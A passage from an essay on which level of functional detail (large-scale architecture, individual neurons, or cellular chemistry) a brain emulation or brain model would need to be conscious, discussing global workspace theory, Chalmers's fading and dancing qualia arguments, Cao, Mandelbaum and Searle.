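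Uses in other diseases are further behind. Models of Alzheimer's disease have yet to guide anyone's treatment in a controlled trial. Since 2024, Jirsa has also coordinated a European project that aims to use virtual brains to choose medication for schizophrenia, as EBRAINS's *Epinov trial* describes. Schizophrenia has no single large event like a seizure for a model to reproduce, so it will be harder to tell whether a model has been fitted to the illness or to noise in the data.

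## The view that the right large-scale architecture is enough

Spaun and the Virtual Epileptic Patient both leave out almost everything that happens inside a neuron, but they are organised very differently. Spaun holds a list in memory, chooses a next step and draws an answer. The epilepsy model only passes activity from region to region. According to one family of theories, such differences in organisation decide whether a system is conscious, and the missing biology matters only if the organisation depends on it.

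These theories rest on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's states do, not on what the system is made of. A functionalist still has to choose a functional grain, the level of detail at which two systems' causal roles must match for the systems to count as functionally the same. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report by 19 philosophers and scientists, approaches this choice using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The most abstract level covers only which outputs follow from which inputs. The middle level covers the algorithm, meaning the information-carrying states a system goes through and the rules for moving between them. The lowest level covers the physical parts.

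Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, assuming that consciousness depends on the middle of Marr's three levels, the algorithm. If so, two systems that always give the same answers could differ in consciousness because they use different steps, but replacing a system's parts with others that follow the same steps would not affect its consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's levels to sort objections to digital consciousness, since people who reject it often have different levels in mind.

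Descriptions at the middle level, that of the algorithm, can vary widely in detail. They can specify what each of the brain's 86 billion neurons contributes, or only how a few dozen large systems exchange signals. People who think the right architecture is enough hold that the coarser description includes everything required for consciousness.

### The case for a coarse grain

The main evidence comes from experiments that compare conscious and unconscious perception in the same brain. In one study that Butlin and colleagues describe, van Vugt and colleagues (2018) trained monkeys to look towards one place if they saw a faint stimulus and towards another if they did not. Activity in early visual areas tracked whether the stimulus was there, while activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, followed the monkeys' responses, even when they reported a stimulus that wasn't there.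 Signals from unseen stimuli tended to fade before they reached the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had the same neurons, ion channels and neurotransmitters on every trial, so the difference between seeing a stimulus and missing it seems to lie in how far the signal travelled.

However, such comparisons can only reveal what differs between the two conditions. If consciousness also needs living cells with a particular chemistry, the experiment could not have shown this, because those cells were present on every trial.

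Another argument is that at least some fine detail must be unnecessary for consciousness, because no two brains have the same neurons in the same arrangement, yet presumably everyone reading this is conscious. This doesn't show how much detail is unnecessary.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a neuronal version of it. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says global workspace theory is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, though he doubts that anyone can currently settle whether AI is conscious.

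On this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, or modules, that recognise faces, retrieve memories, plan movements and so on. They work in parallel and mostly without awareness. They share a workspace that can hold very little at once, so their contents compete to enter it. The workspace makes the winning content available to all the modules, and a content is conscious while it is in the workspace. Butlin and colleagues give the example of someone planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, remembers past meals, imagines how a dish will taste and thinks about how the guests will get on. Throughout, the workspace holds the goal and passes results between the modules involved.

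In the neural version of global workspace theory, neurons with long fibres form the workspace by linking distant areas, particularly in the frontal and parietal parts of the cortex. Once a signal is strong enough, feedback between these areas suddenly makes the activity self-sustaining, which Dehaene calls ignition. In people, the widespread activity that accompanies conscious perception appears about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus.

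The theory itself explains only why some information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, which philosophers call access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) make the further claim that this also accounts for subjective experience. They postulate that global availability is "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state", but someone can accept all the experiments and still reject this postulate.

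On this view, a model needs parts that can hold distinguishable contents, a small shared store, some way of selecting what enters the store, and a route from the store back to the parts. None of these requires spikes or synapses.

### Higher-order and attention schema theories

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Seeing a red apple involves representing the apple, and seeing it consciously also involves representing that first representation. In perceptual reality monitoring, a recent higher-order theory, a mechanism separates reliable perceptions from imagination and noise, and passes the reliable ones to the system that forms beliefs.

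Supporters cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham (2006). People identified a briefly shown shape equally accurately under two viewing conditions, but they said they had seen it, rather than guessed, more often in one condition than in the other. Workspace theory would have trouble explaining a change in consciousness without a change in performance, because a broadcast ought to help with the task.

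The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory requires a different kind of self-model. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the schema as the brain's simplified model of its own attention. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) explains that a system without this schema could still attend to things, but unconsciously and with less control.

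These theories require a model to have an extra layer of representation, but not finer biological parts. The closest thing to an exception is a requirement that Butlin and colleagues draw from higher-order theories, for a "quality space" in which similar stimuli get similar codes. Red, for example, lies closer to orange than to green. A model could provide such a space with a list of numbers for each region, though not with a single activity level.

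### The indicator approach

Butlin and colleagues list 14 indicator properties, four of them from workspace theory, without choosing between theories. They argue that a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious. The estimate depends on how closely the system matches a theory, how well the evidence supports that theory, and how plausible computational functionalism is. For example, someone might assign a probability of 0.5 to functionalism, 0.4 to workspace theory if functionalism is true, and 0.5 to a particular model having a workspace enough like the human one. Multiplying these gives 0.1, and other theories could add to it.

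In 2023 they found no AI system that was a strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, sets out the method more formally. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which extends the approach, the 2025 paper also argues that the method can accommodate theories outside computational functionalism. The original indicators concern consciousness in general, and a separate list by Campero (2024) covers experiences that feel good or bad. A model could therefore do well on the workspace indicators without there being any reason to think it could suffer.

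### Applying the workspace criteria to two brain models

The case studies in the 2023 report are AI systems, such as language models and an agent that controls a virtual rodent. The four workspace indicators can be applied to brain models too:

- GWT-1: several specialised modules that can work in parallel
- GWT-2: a workspace with limited capacity, and an attention mechanism that selects what enters it
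- GWT-3: broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules, including those that process the senses
- GWT-4: attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can query one module after another during a complex task

The epilepsy model has 162 regions working in parallel, but none is specialised. The region labelled as visual cortex runs the same equations as the rest and does not process visual information. The model has no workspace, and it performs no selection because its connection strengths are fixed. The coupling pulls a region's activity towards that of its neighbours, whereas a content that gains access to a workspace suppresses competing contents.

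A spreading seizure is the closest thing in the model to a broadcast. Like ignition, it begins abruptly and spreads to distant regions. But it has no content, because high activity in a region means only that the region is seizing. No other region could use that signal to recognise, remember or decide anything, so the model doesn't meet GWT-3. It also doesn't meet GWT-4, because it has no task and no modules to query. In people, widespread seizures usually cause a loss of consciousness, so far-reaching activity can't be sufficient for consciousness.

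The neural mass model fails because it keeps only the total activity in each large region of cortex, and pictures of two different faces may produce about the same total. A model with even fewer parts, such as 20, could preserve the difference between the faces if each part held a list of numbers instead of a single number.

Spaun does preserve content. It has specialised modules for vision, memory, reward and movement, which meets GWT-1. Its code for "3 in first position" represents that digit and its place, and the module that moves the arm uses the code to draw a 3.

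The evidence that Spaun meets GWT-2 is mixed. Its memory has a limited capacity, and its basal ganglia select which information goes where. However, the competition is between possible actions. Digits never compete for entry into memory, because Spaun sees only one character at a time.

GWT-3 is harder for Spaun to meet because information travels only along the routes that the current step opens, rather than becoming available to every module at once. Spaun's visual system also appears to work only forwards from the image, so the contents of memory cannot affect visual processing. For GWT-4, Spaun does choose each step according to the contents of its memory, for example when it counts or looks up an item in a list, but it can choose only from operations that its designers built in.

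Assessors could credit Spaun with anything from a single indicator to most of a workspace, depending on how strict they are. Spaun fits the other theories less well. The module that cleans up its noisy memories does something a little like monitoring, but it outputs a digit, not a judgement about whether Spaun's perception was reliable. Spaun also doesn't seem to have a model of its own attention.

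Evidence from people cannot settle which assessor is right, because it shows that a process is sufficient in the human brain but not how much of that process could be removed. Butlin and colleagues accept this limitation. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with AI. Engineers have been trying to build systems with global workspaces since the 1990s, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

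### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turn this looseness into an objection. For each proposed basis of consciousness, they argue, there is a tiny network that has the required property but that hardly anyone would call conscious:

- Two neurons that connect to each other are enough for recurrent processing.
- Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony.
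- Seven can compete, settle on a winner and hold that state for a while.
- Two can form a loop between perception and action, as in a thermostat, where a temperature sensor controls a heater switch.
- Nine can score highly on a measure of complexity that Tononi and Edelman proposed in 1998.

If the property were sufficient for consciousness, the tiny network would be conscious. Herzog and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that it isn't, from which they conclude that the property is at most necessary and something else has to be added. They offer no test for this premise, only the expectation that readers will not want to attribute consciousness to the network.

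The nine-neuron example is less impressive than it sounds, because the network stays small only if each neuron can be as complicated as necessary. Herzog and colleagues give so few neurons a rich range of states by letting each one hold any number of bits. Groups of three neurons agree on the first bit in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25 and so on, so the whole process takes less than 200 milliseconds however many bits there are.

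Herzog and colleagues say that adding attention to a small network takes only one extra input from a second group of neurons. They don't build a miniature workspace, but one is easy to design. A light detector, a sound detector and a motor could share a memory with room for one item. The memory would store the stronger signal, block the weaker one, send the stored signal back to all three, and favour light after holding a sound. A few dozen units would probably be enough to meet the first three indicators as written, and the fourth in a rudimentary form.

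### A simulated workspace with 960 neurons

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, used only 960 simulated neurons to model part of a workspace. Their network has four levels of cortex, each with two columns, one for each of two competing stimuli. Each column contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons. Fast connections carry signals up the levels, and slower, more diffuse ones carry them back down.

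A very brief stimulus sends a pulse of activity up through the levels, and the pulse dies away. If the stimulus lasts longer than a critical time, the higher levels send back enough excitation to keep the lower ones active. The columns for that stimulus then stay active together for 200 to 300 milliseconds and inhibit the columns for its rival. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same near-threshold, 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, and this later activity tended to be either weak or strong, with little in between. The later activity did not occur when they disabled the downward connections.

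The network can also ignite by itself, starting from the top level, and a stimulus that arrives during this activity fails to trigger its own ignition. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that something similar happens in inattentional blindness, when people absorbed in one task fail to notice something in plain view. An earlier paper, *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003), simulated the attentional blink, in which noticing one stimulus makes people miss another that soon follows.

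The 2005 network has ignition but lacks most of the workspace. It has real competition and a small amount of content, which is which of two stimuli is present. But all its columns share one basic design, so it has no specialised modules, and nothing uses the result. Dehaene and Changeux say that in a more complete model, ignition would spread to further areas and so broadcast the stimulus to many processors.

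Just 960 simple neurons can produce ignition, which is a problem for anyone who thinks ignition is sufficient for consciousness. Meeting all four indicators is harder, but perhaps not much harder. A few hundred more neurons could steer a wheel, store the last stimulus and bias the next selection, and few people would believe that experience began when someone connected the last of them.

The theories are easy to satisfy, and the online essay *Google could build a conscious AI in three months* concludes from this that plausible digital consciousness might arrive soon. Its author doubts the literal claim in the title but thinks something close to it is true. Herzog and colleagues conclude instead that the theories are incomplete. Which conclusion seems better depends on whether one trusts the theories more than the intuition that small networks aren't conscious.

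### Richness, degrees and minimal minds

A defender of the workspace theory can add a requirement of scale or richness. That requirement can't be a number of neurons because, as Herzog and colleagues point out, a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to the ones beside it, seems no more likely to be conscious than a line of three.

A better requirement would set a minimum for how many different contents the workspace can hold and how many specialised modules can use them. This fits the purpose of a workspace, which is to coordinate those modules. With two possible contents and one simple output, there is almost nothing to coordinate. It is hard to decide where to set the minimum, however. Butlin and colleagues find moderate interpretations of the theories attractive but see no clear empirical support for preferring them to stricter or looser ones. Studies of animals might eventually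 help by showing whether the abilities associated with consciousness tend to occur together in species that have a certain kind of workspace.

Another option is to drop the cut-off and treat consciousness as a matter of degree, so that a very small workspace would be very slightly conscious. Butlin and colleagues leave this open, along with the possibilities that consciousness varies along several dimensions or has borderline cases in which there is no fact of the matter. Their indicators are for estimating how likely a system is to be conscious, not how conscious it is. The graded view is compatible with ignition, which is all or nothing, if each content within a system is either conscious or not, while whole systems differ in how conscious they are.

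Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, accepts that even the tiny networks have minds of a sort. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he asks how people who don't understand why they themselves are conscious can be so sure that extremely simple minds are not. He treats consciousness as intrinsic to computation and every physical process as a computation. He acknowledges that this is a kind of panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is everywhere.

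According to notes of a 2016 interview published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he ranks systems by how well they fit the concept of consciousness. Features such as learning from rewards or monitoring one's own thoughts improve the fit, but nothing has a fit of zero. By that standard Spaun, which learns from rewards, would presumably rank above the epilepsy model, and neither would be excluded.

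Tomasik also questions the evidence for workspace theory. People judge what they were conscious of by consulting their memories, and information that the brain never broadcast left no memory. They would therefore deny having been conscious of it whether or not they were. This is a fair point about reports, but it isn't positive evidence that the information was conscious.

The forum post *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* uses the small network argument to reach a more cautious version of his conclusion, that theories of this kind cannot justifiably rule out panpsychism. Herzog and colleagues had already raised a problem for minimal minds. If someone connects two three-neuron networks that each have a little consciousness, it is unclear whether the result is one mind, two, or a new one for every combination of neurons that meets the criterion. A brain contains a vast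 number of such combinations, yet people seem to have one unified experience.

The appeal to richness is the only one of these replies that lets the theory distinguish conscious brain models from unconscious ones. It also depends more than the others on evidence that nobody has yet.

### When less detail is enough and more is not

If consciousness depends only on large-scale architecture, a model with a few million simple units could be a serious candidate for it. A successor to Spaun would be a candidate if it had many competing contents, broadcast them to all its modules and let its memory influence its vision. A perfect molecular model of one cubic millimetre of cortex would not be a candidate, because it would contain no modules to coordinate. A model with 86 billion realistic neurons connected at random would not be one either.

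Even a correctly wired emulation could be unconscious. In a simulation, Dehaene and Changeux varied a current representing the neuromodulators that keep the brain awake. At a high setting, a stimulus of 5 milliseconds could ignite the network. At a lower setting it took more than 30 milliseconds, and below that even long, intense stimuli had no lasting effect. The 2025 definition of a minimal brain emulation does not require neuromodulation, so an emulation could satisfy it and remain in something like a coma. Preventing this might not require much more biological detail, since a single adjustable current represented all of those neuromodulators in the simulation.

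## The view that each neuron's causal role must be copied

Workspace theorists have yet to establish how much of a workspace is enough for consciousness. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argues that a copy will have the same experiences as the original if it keeps all of the original's organisation down to a fine enough grain, which in a brain probably means the role of every neuron. The maker of such a copy would not need to know which roles matter for consciousness, because none would be missing. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, calls this kind of view mainstream functionalism and describes it as the dominant position today, though he rejects it himself.

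Chalmers calls his claim the principle of organizational invariance. He defines a system's functional organisation as a number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on outside inputs. The rules also cover the system's outputs. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of. This definition is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation. For two systems to have the same experiences, they must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin could share someone's organisation without sharing their experiences.

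A description is "fine enough" if it determines everything the system is able or disposed to do. Describing the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be too coarse. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description would probably be fine enough, and he allows that a coarser one might be too. He presents the principle as a law of nature, so being able to imagine a perfect copy without experience is not an objection to it.

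### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers supposes that a perfect functional copy could lack them, then tries to show that this leads somewhere implausible:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into a copy of Robot, one neuron at a time. Each chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces, and sends out the same signals.
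3. The organisation stays the same at every stage, so the person's behaviour does too.
4. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades along the way.
5. It is implausible that it vanishes at a single step. Replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
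6. If it fades, then someone partway through has only faint experiences but believes they are vivid.
7. It is implausible that a rational person whose thinking is working normally could be so wrong about their own experience.
8. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers imagines Joe, who is partway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about noise that he hears as a distant rumble.

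The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might know he was going blind but be unable to tell anyone. He would want to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief, or a feeling of horror, would have to correspond to some change in how Joe's brain works, and there has been no such change. Some blind people with brain damage do insist that they can see, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

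The step from Joe to Robot is open to a different objection. Robot also praises the uniforms, and anyone who thinks Robot has no experience already believes that chips can produce false reports. It is unclear why that person should trust the reports of a brain that is half chips. Chalmers answers that if Robot has no experience, there is no one to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious being who is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, mentions a related complaint by the philosopher Ned Block, that the argument begs the question. The two sides already disagree about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same.

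### Dancing qualia

Chalmers also argues against the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where the person sees red. If the experiences at the two ends of the series differ as much as red and blue, then somewhere along it two systems must differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps could not add up to so large a difference.

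Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch between it and the original neurons. Each flip would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue or back again, but the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, since the change is immediate and the person could be paying full attention. He adds that if a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, everyone's experiences might be shifting all the time, because the molecules in their neurons constantly change.

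Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find the result absurd. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal from the back, introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience. Chalmers says that anyone who tried the experiment would report no change, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the set-up guarantees that report whether or not the experience changes, so the report is not evidence for either side. Chalmers's argument therefore depends on the general principle that rational people notice large changes in their experience. The evidence for that principle comes from ordinary life, where changes in experience accompany changes in how the brain works.

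Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. For example, it does not rule out that a change of speed alters experience, because a circuit that ran much faster or slower than the surrounding brain could not take over from the neurons. He thinks such an effect is unlikely. The argument would not cover the human-scale simulation that ran 120 times slower than real time, even if it had copied a brain correctly.

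### Replacing one neuron, and replacing 100,000

Both arguments require that Joe's behaviour and beliefs stay the same, which requires copying the brain's functions in fine detail. A replacement part has to send its neighbours the signals that the original would have sent. This is at least easy to picture for a single neuron. The chip receives whatever arrives at the neuron's synapses, works out when the neuron would have fired, and releases the right chemicals at the right moments. The neighbouring neurons receive the same input as before, so they and everything that depends on them respond in the same way.

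Now suppose that surgeons remove 100,000 neurons from the visual cortex and install a device that computes only their average firing rate, as a neural mass model might. (An average cortical region in the epilepsy model stands for about a thousand times as many.) The neighbouring neurons no longer receive:

- **The identity of the neurons that fired.** A neighbour may have a strong synapse from one of them and a weak synapse, or none, from another.
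- **The timing of each spike.** Two spikes that arrive together can make a neuron fire when the same two, arriving separately, would not.
- **Separate excitation and inhibition**, if the average covers both kinds of cell.
- **Input at particular places.** The effect of a signal can depend on which branch of the receiving neuron it reaches.
- **The pairings that drive learning.** Many synapses grow stronger or weaker according to what the two neurons they join are doing.
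- **Chemicals released by particular cells**, including those that spread beyond the synapse.

If the neurons fire ten times a second on average, about 1,000 of the 100,000 fire in a given millisecond. There are roughly 10²⁴³⁰ ways to choose 1,000 neurons from 100,000, and the averaged variable has the same value for all of them.

Engineers could add a converter that turned the average back into 100,000 separate outputs, for example by generating random spikes on each one at the right overall rate. Neighbours that respond only to the total would behave much as before. But neurons in the visual cortex respond to different features of a scene, so neighbours that depend on which neurons fired would receive noise. The person would probably misidentify objects or complain that part of the scene had dissolved.

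If that happened, Joe's experience might fade, but he would say so and would no longer be mistaken. Chalmers makes a similar point about falling asleep, when experience fades and the brain's functioning changes with it. Neither case is absurd, so the argument gives no reason to think that experience would survive replacing neurons with averages.

Chalmers's argument also gives no reason to think that a neural mass model is unconscious. It implies only that surgeons could not turn a conscious brain into such a model by steps that leave behaviour and belief unchanged. If workspace theory is correct, a coarse model with a rich enough workspace could still be conscious, but its makers would need to rely on that theory instead of on Chalmers. By his own definition, his argument would also cover a model built from averages over small groups of neurons if those averages turned out to determine everything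 a person was disposed to do.

A minimal brain emulation could have a part for every neuron and still fall outside Chalmers's argument, if its point neurons respond differently from the cells they stand for or its synapses never change.

Fine detail matters at the boundary between a part of the brain and its neighbours. A single device that replaced all 100,000 neurons and reproduced every outgoing signal would leave the rest of the brain undisturbed, whatever happened inside the device. Pelczar takes this idea much further, using a version of the dancing qualia argument to defend the view that experience depends only on how the brain's outputs to the body depend on its inputs. On this view, even Blockhead, an imaginary system that controls a body by looking up each response in an enormous set of spreadsheets, could have experiences.

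A defender of the neuron-level view can reply that the replaced part now includes whatever formed Joe's beliefs. While each neuron or chip played its old role, there was good reason to think Joe still had those beliefs. With a lookup table, that is in doubt, so there may be no one who holds a mistaken belief. Pelczar can answer this because he argues separately that beliefs also depend only on inputs and outputs. Few functionalists would accept that claim, but it shows that Chalmers's argument needs an account of belief to keep it from applying to Blockhead too.

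### A nation of people acting as neurons

In his best-known objection to functionalism, which Chalmers discusses, Block describes how the population of China could in principle organise itself to work like a brain. Each person would follow the rules for a neuron and exchange signals with others, and the network could control a body. Block thinks it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind in addition to the participants' own minds.

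China has about 1.4 billion people, so each would have to do the work of about 60 neurons to match the brain's 86 billion. Chalmers accepts that one person could do the work of many neurons. In the extreme case, one person does the work of all of them and keeps written records of every neuron's state. If this produced any experiences, they would belong to the whole system and not to that person.

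Chalmers replies that consciousness arising from 100 billion cells is just as counterintuitive, yet it happens, so intuition is a poor guide here. He also extends the replacement argument by replacing the neurons one at a time with tiny people instead of chips. If Joe cannot be wrong about everything he feels, the nation must be conscious as well. This reply is only as strong as the original argument. Someone who is more confident that the nation has no experience than that Joe could not be mistaken can reasonably reject the neuron-level view.

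Block's example does not support coarse models. If each province of the nation reported a single number to the others, the nation would no longer match a brain at the level of neurons, and Chalmers's reply would not apply.

### How much a neuron does

Chalmers assumes that a chip could have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that there are far more of these than philosophers have usually considered, and that very few materials could reproduce them all. Her examples and sources include:

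- Nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through brain tissue and affects cells without needing a synapse.
- ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, which neurons also use as a signal.
- Astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that help to regulate synapses. In fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses.
- Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. They can fire local spikes and release transmitter with little or no effect on the cell body, so the whole neuron may not be the right unit to replace.
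- Changes within the neuron itself, which affect how it will respond next time.

Cao thinks evolution has left the brain's energy supply and its signalling too entangled to separate. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), published in *Philosophy of Science*, makes a similar argument about the trade-offs that any physical system must make between energy and information. Cao also argues that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, so a chip that had to do this for a whole neuron might never be fast enough to keep up with the neurons around it.

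This view is compatible with organizational invariance, as Cao says. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also points out that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar materials could have the required organization. In that case, any system that matched a brain's organization would share its experiences, but nobody could build one out of silicon. Pelczar contrasts Cao's view that biology matters because of what it does with Block's view that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its function.

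Engineers have begun to reproduce a few items on the list in hardware. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes an analog circuit from 1991 that produced the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron in response to an input current. In 2020, researchers connected an organic device to living dopamine-releasing cells, and the dopamine changed the strength of the artificial synapse. Each device reproduces one or two functions. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of one.

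The difficulty is greatest partway through the replacement, when a chip surrounded by living cells has to release real nitric oxide and real ATP. A complete emulation has no living neighbours, so it only has to calculate how these chemicals would affect the simulated neurons, though this could be slow and take a lot of computing power. Chalmers's story is about physical chips, so it leaves open whether a calculated effect counts as playing the same causal role.

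Peter Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao's influence, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. He argues that functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer, or an arm rises a millimetre higher, something has changed. As surgeons replace more neurons, these differences will accumulate, and experience could change "first a little, then a lot."

Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so the same brain in the same situation could have produced a range of responses, and a chip need only produce one of them. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar allowance for emulations. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity changes them, so small differences compound over time.

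The fact that small errors compound doesn't defeat Chalmers's reply, because the brain's own noise compounds too. A brain that had fired slightly differently this morning would also be in a different state by evening, and nobody would count that difference as a failure of copying. A consistent error is more serious, because if every chip were a millisecond late, the system could drift into a state the original would never have reached. Even then, tiny differences in timing would not explain how Joe could be wrong about nearly all his experience. If the differences became large enough for Joe to notice, the chips would have failed to preserve his organisation, and the case would no longer count against the principle.

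### Mandelbaum's argument against copying the connectome

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that a copy of someone's connectome, the wiring diagram of their brain, would probably not reproduce their mind, because it leaves out the chemicals that alter how neurons behave. Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off or change its rhythm, and in the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

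Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. One is the biological theory of consciousness, associated with Block, which holds that experience requires the brain's particular machinery. Mandelbaum considers this theory a serious possibility but does not claim it is true. The other option, which he calls subneural functionalism, holds that the relevant causal roles lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. Either option would make whole-brain emulation much less appealing, because it was supposed to work without a complete understanding of the brain or a copy of every molecule.

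The argument is strong against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram is enough. It is weaker against the neuron-level view, because a neuron's response to dopamine is part of its causal role. Including dopamine also wouldn't always require very fine detail. Neuromodulators spread widely, so a model might represent one with a single concentration for each small volume of tissue, which is coarser than neuron-level detail. A model can therefore include more than the connectome and still be far less detailed than a copy of every molecule.

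Mandelbaum also presents Block's argument from a memory experiment. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then points to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters but have access to only a few, so consciousness cannot consist in being available for report. Mandelbaum notes that others dispute this reading. Even if Block is right, the experiment counts against workspace and higher-order theories, not against functionalism in general. People might consciously see the unreported letters because of the detailed organisation of neurons in visual areas, which a neuron-by-neuron copy would preserve.

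In the last part of the paper, Mandelbaum suggests that desires seem to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. It might also have no beliefs, since part of what makes something a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. Such copies would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. This is plausible for a copy that left out the chemistry of motivation. But a copy that reproduced every neuron's role would by definition do what the original would have done, including going to work. This would be true even if it felt nothing and philosophers disagreed about whether to call its internal states desires.

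### The dilemma of grain

Every choice of functional grain has an awkward result.

| What has to match | Systems it lets in | Systems it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of the whole brain | Blockhead | Systems that behave differently, however brain-like inside |
| Large-scale architecture | Tiny networks, unless the theory adds a requirement of richness | Detailed models with the wrong architecture |
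| The role of each neuron | Silicon brains, Block's nation | Neural mass models and, on a strict reading, Spaun |
| Chemistry and metabolism inside each cell | Living brains, perhaps some molecular machines | Ordinary digital chips |

If the grain is too coarse, functionalism implies that some systems have minds when hardly anyone believes they do. If it is too fine, only living brains qualify, and functionalism becomes hard to distinguish from the view that biology itself is essential. Cao acknowledges that a very fine grain leads to a "biologically chauvinistic" theory of mind and accepts that result. At the finest grain, no two people would match in function, and neither would one person from one moment to the next.

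Requiring an emulation to copy very fine detail might not exclude every machine, however. *Minds, machines, and molecules*, a reply to Godfrey-Smith, argues that Brownian computers, which rely on the random motion of molecules, resemble metabolism in their scale, context and randomness, and could in principle be the basis of an artificial mind. This argument would not help someone running an emulation on ordinary processors.

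Part of the dilemma comes from treating whether a system has the same experiences as another and whether it has any experience at all as one question. Chalmers's principle concerns systems with exactly the same experiences, which is a reason to demand a close match, but a system could have some experience without having anyone else's. Cao cites William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's point that people describe a mental state very coarsely when they say that a human and an octopus are both in pain, and that the two brains also have a good deal in common when described equally coarsely. A coarser match might therefore be enough for pain of some kind, but the replacement arguments cannot show how coarse it could be, since they only cover copies that keep everything.

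Chalmers's rule is to describe the brain in just enough detail to determine what it would do. The rule is useful only if the brain has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom said whole-brain emulation needs, meaning a level at which it can be simulated without modeling finer details. If that level is neurons and synapses, a functionalist has a principled reason to ignore individual molecules. But if the separation occurs only among the molecules, or nowhere, the rule would require a copy far more detailed than most proposed emulations.

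## The view that no digital copy would be conscious at any level of detail

If Cao is right about how much each neuron does, an emulation might have to model individual proteins. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that even an emulation this detailed would not be conscious, because a program on an ordinary computer is the wrong kind of thing to have experiences. John Searle argued that simulating a process does not produce it. Others think consciousness depends on being alive, or on how a machine's physical parts act on one another. All of them can accept that an emulation might behave exactly as the original person would.

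### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In 1980, Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Adding more simulated droplets improves the forecast but still produces no water. He thought brains produce consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, so a program that models the process does not carry it out. He accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain would also be conscious, but he thought no machine gets those powers just by running a program.

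The storm example works because wetness depends on water. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add, and that people can play games on an emulated Atari. Chalmers makes the same kind of argument in reply to Searle. He says that wetness and digestion depend on particular substances, but that some properties depend only on how a system's parts are organised, so anything that reproduces the organisation has those properties too. He thinks consciousness is one of them.

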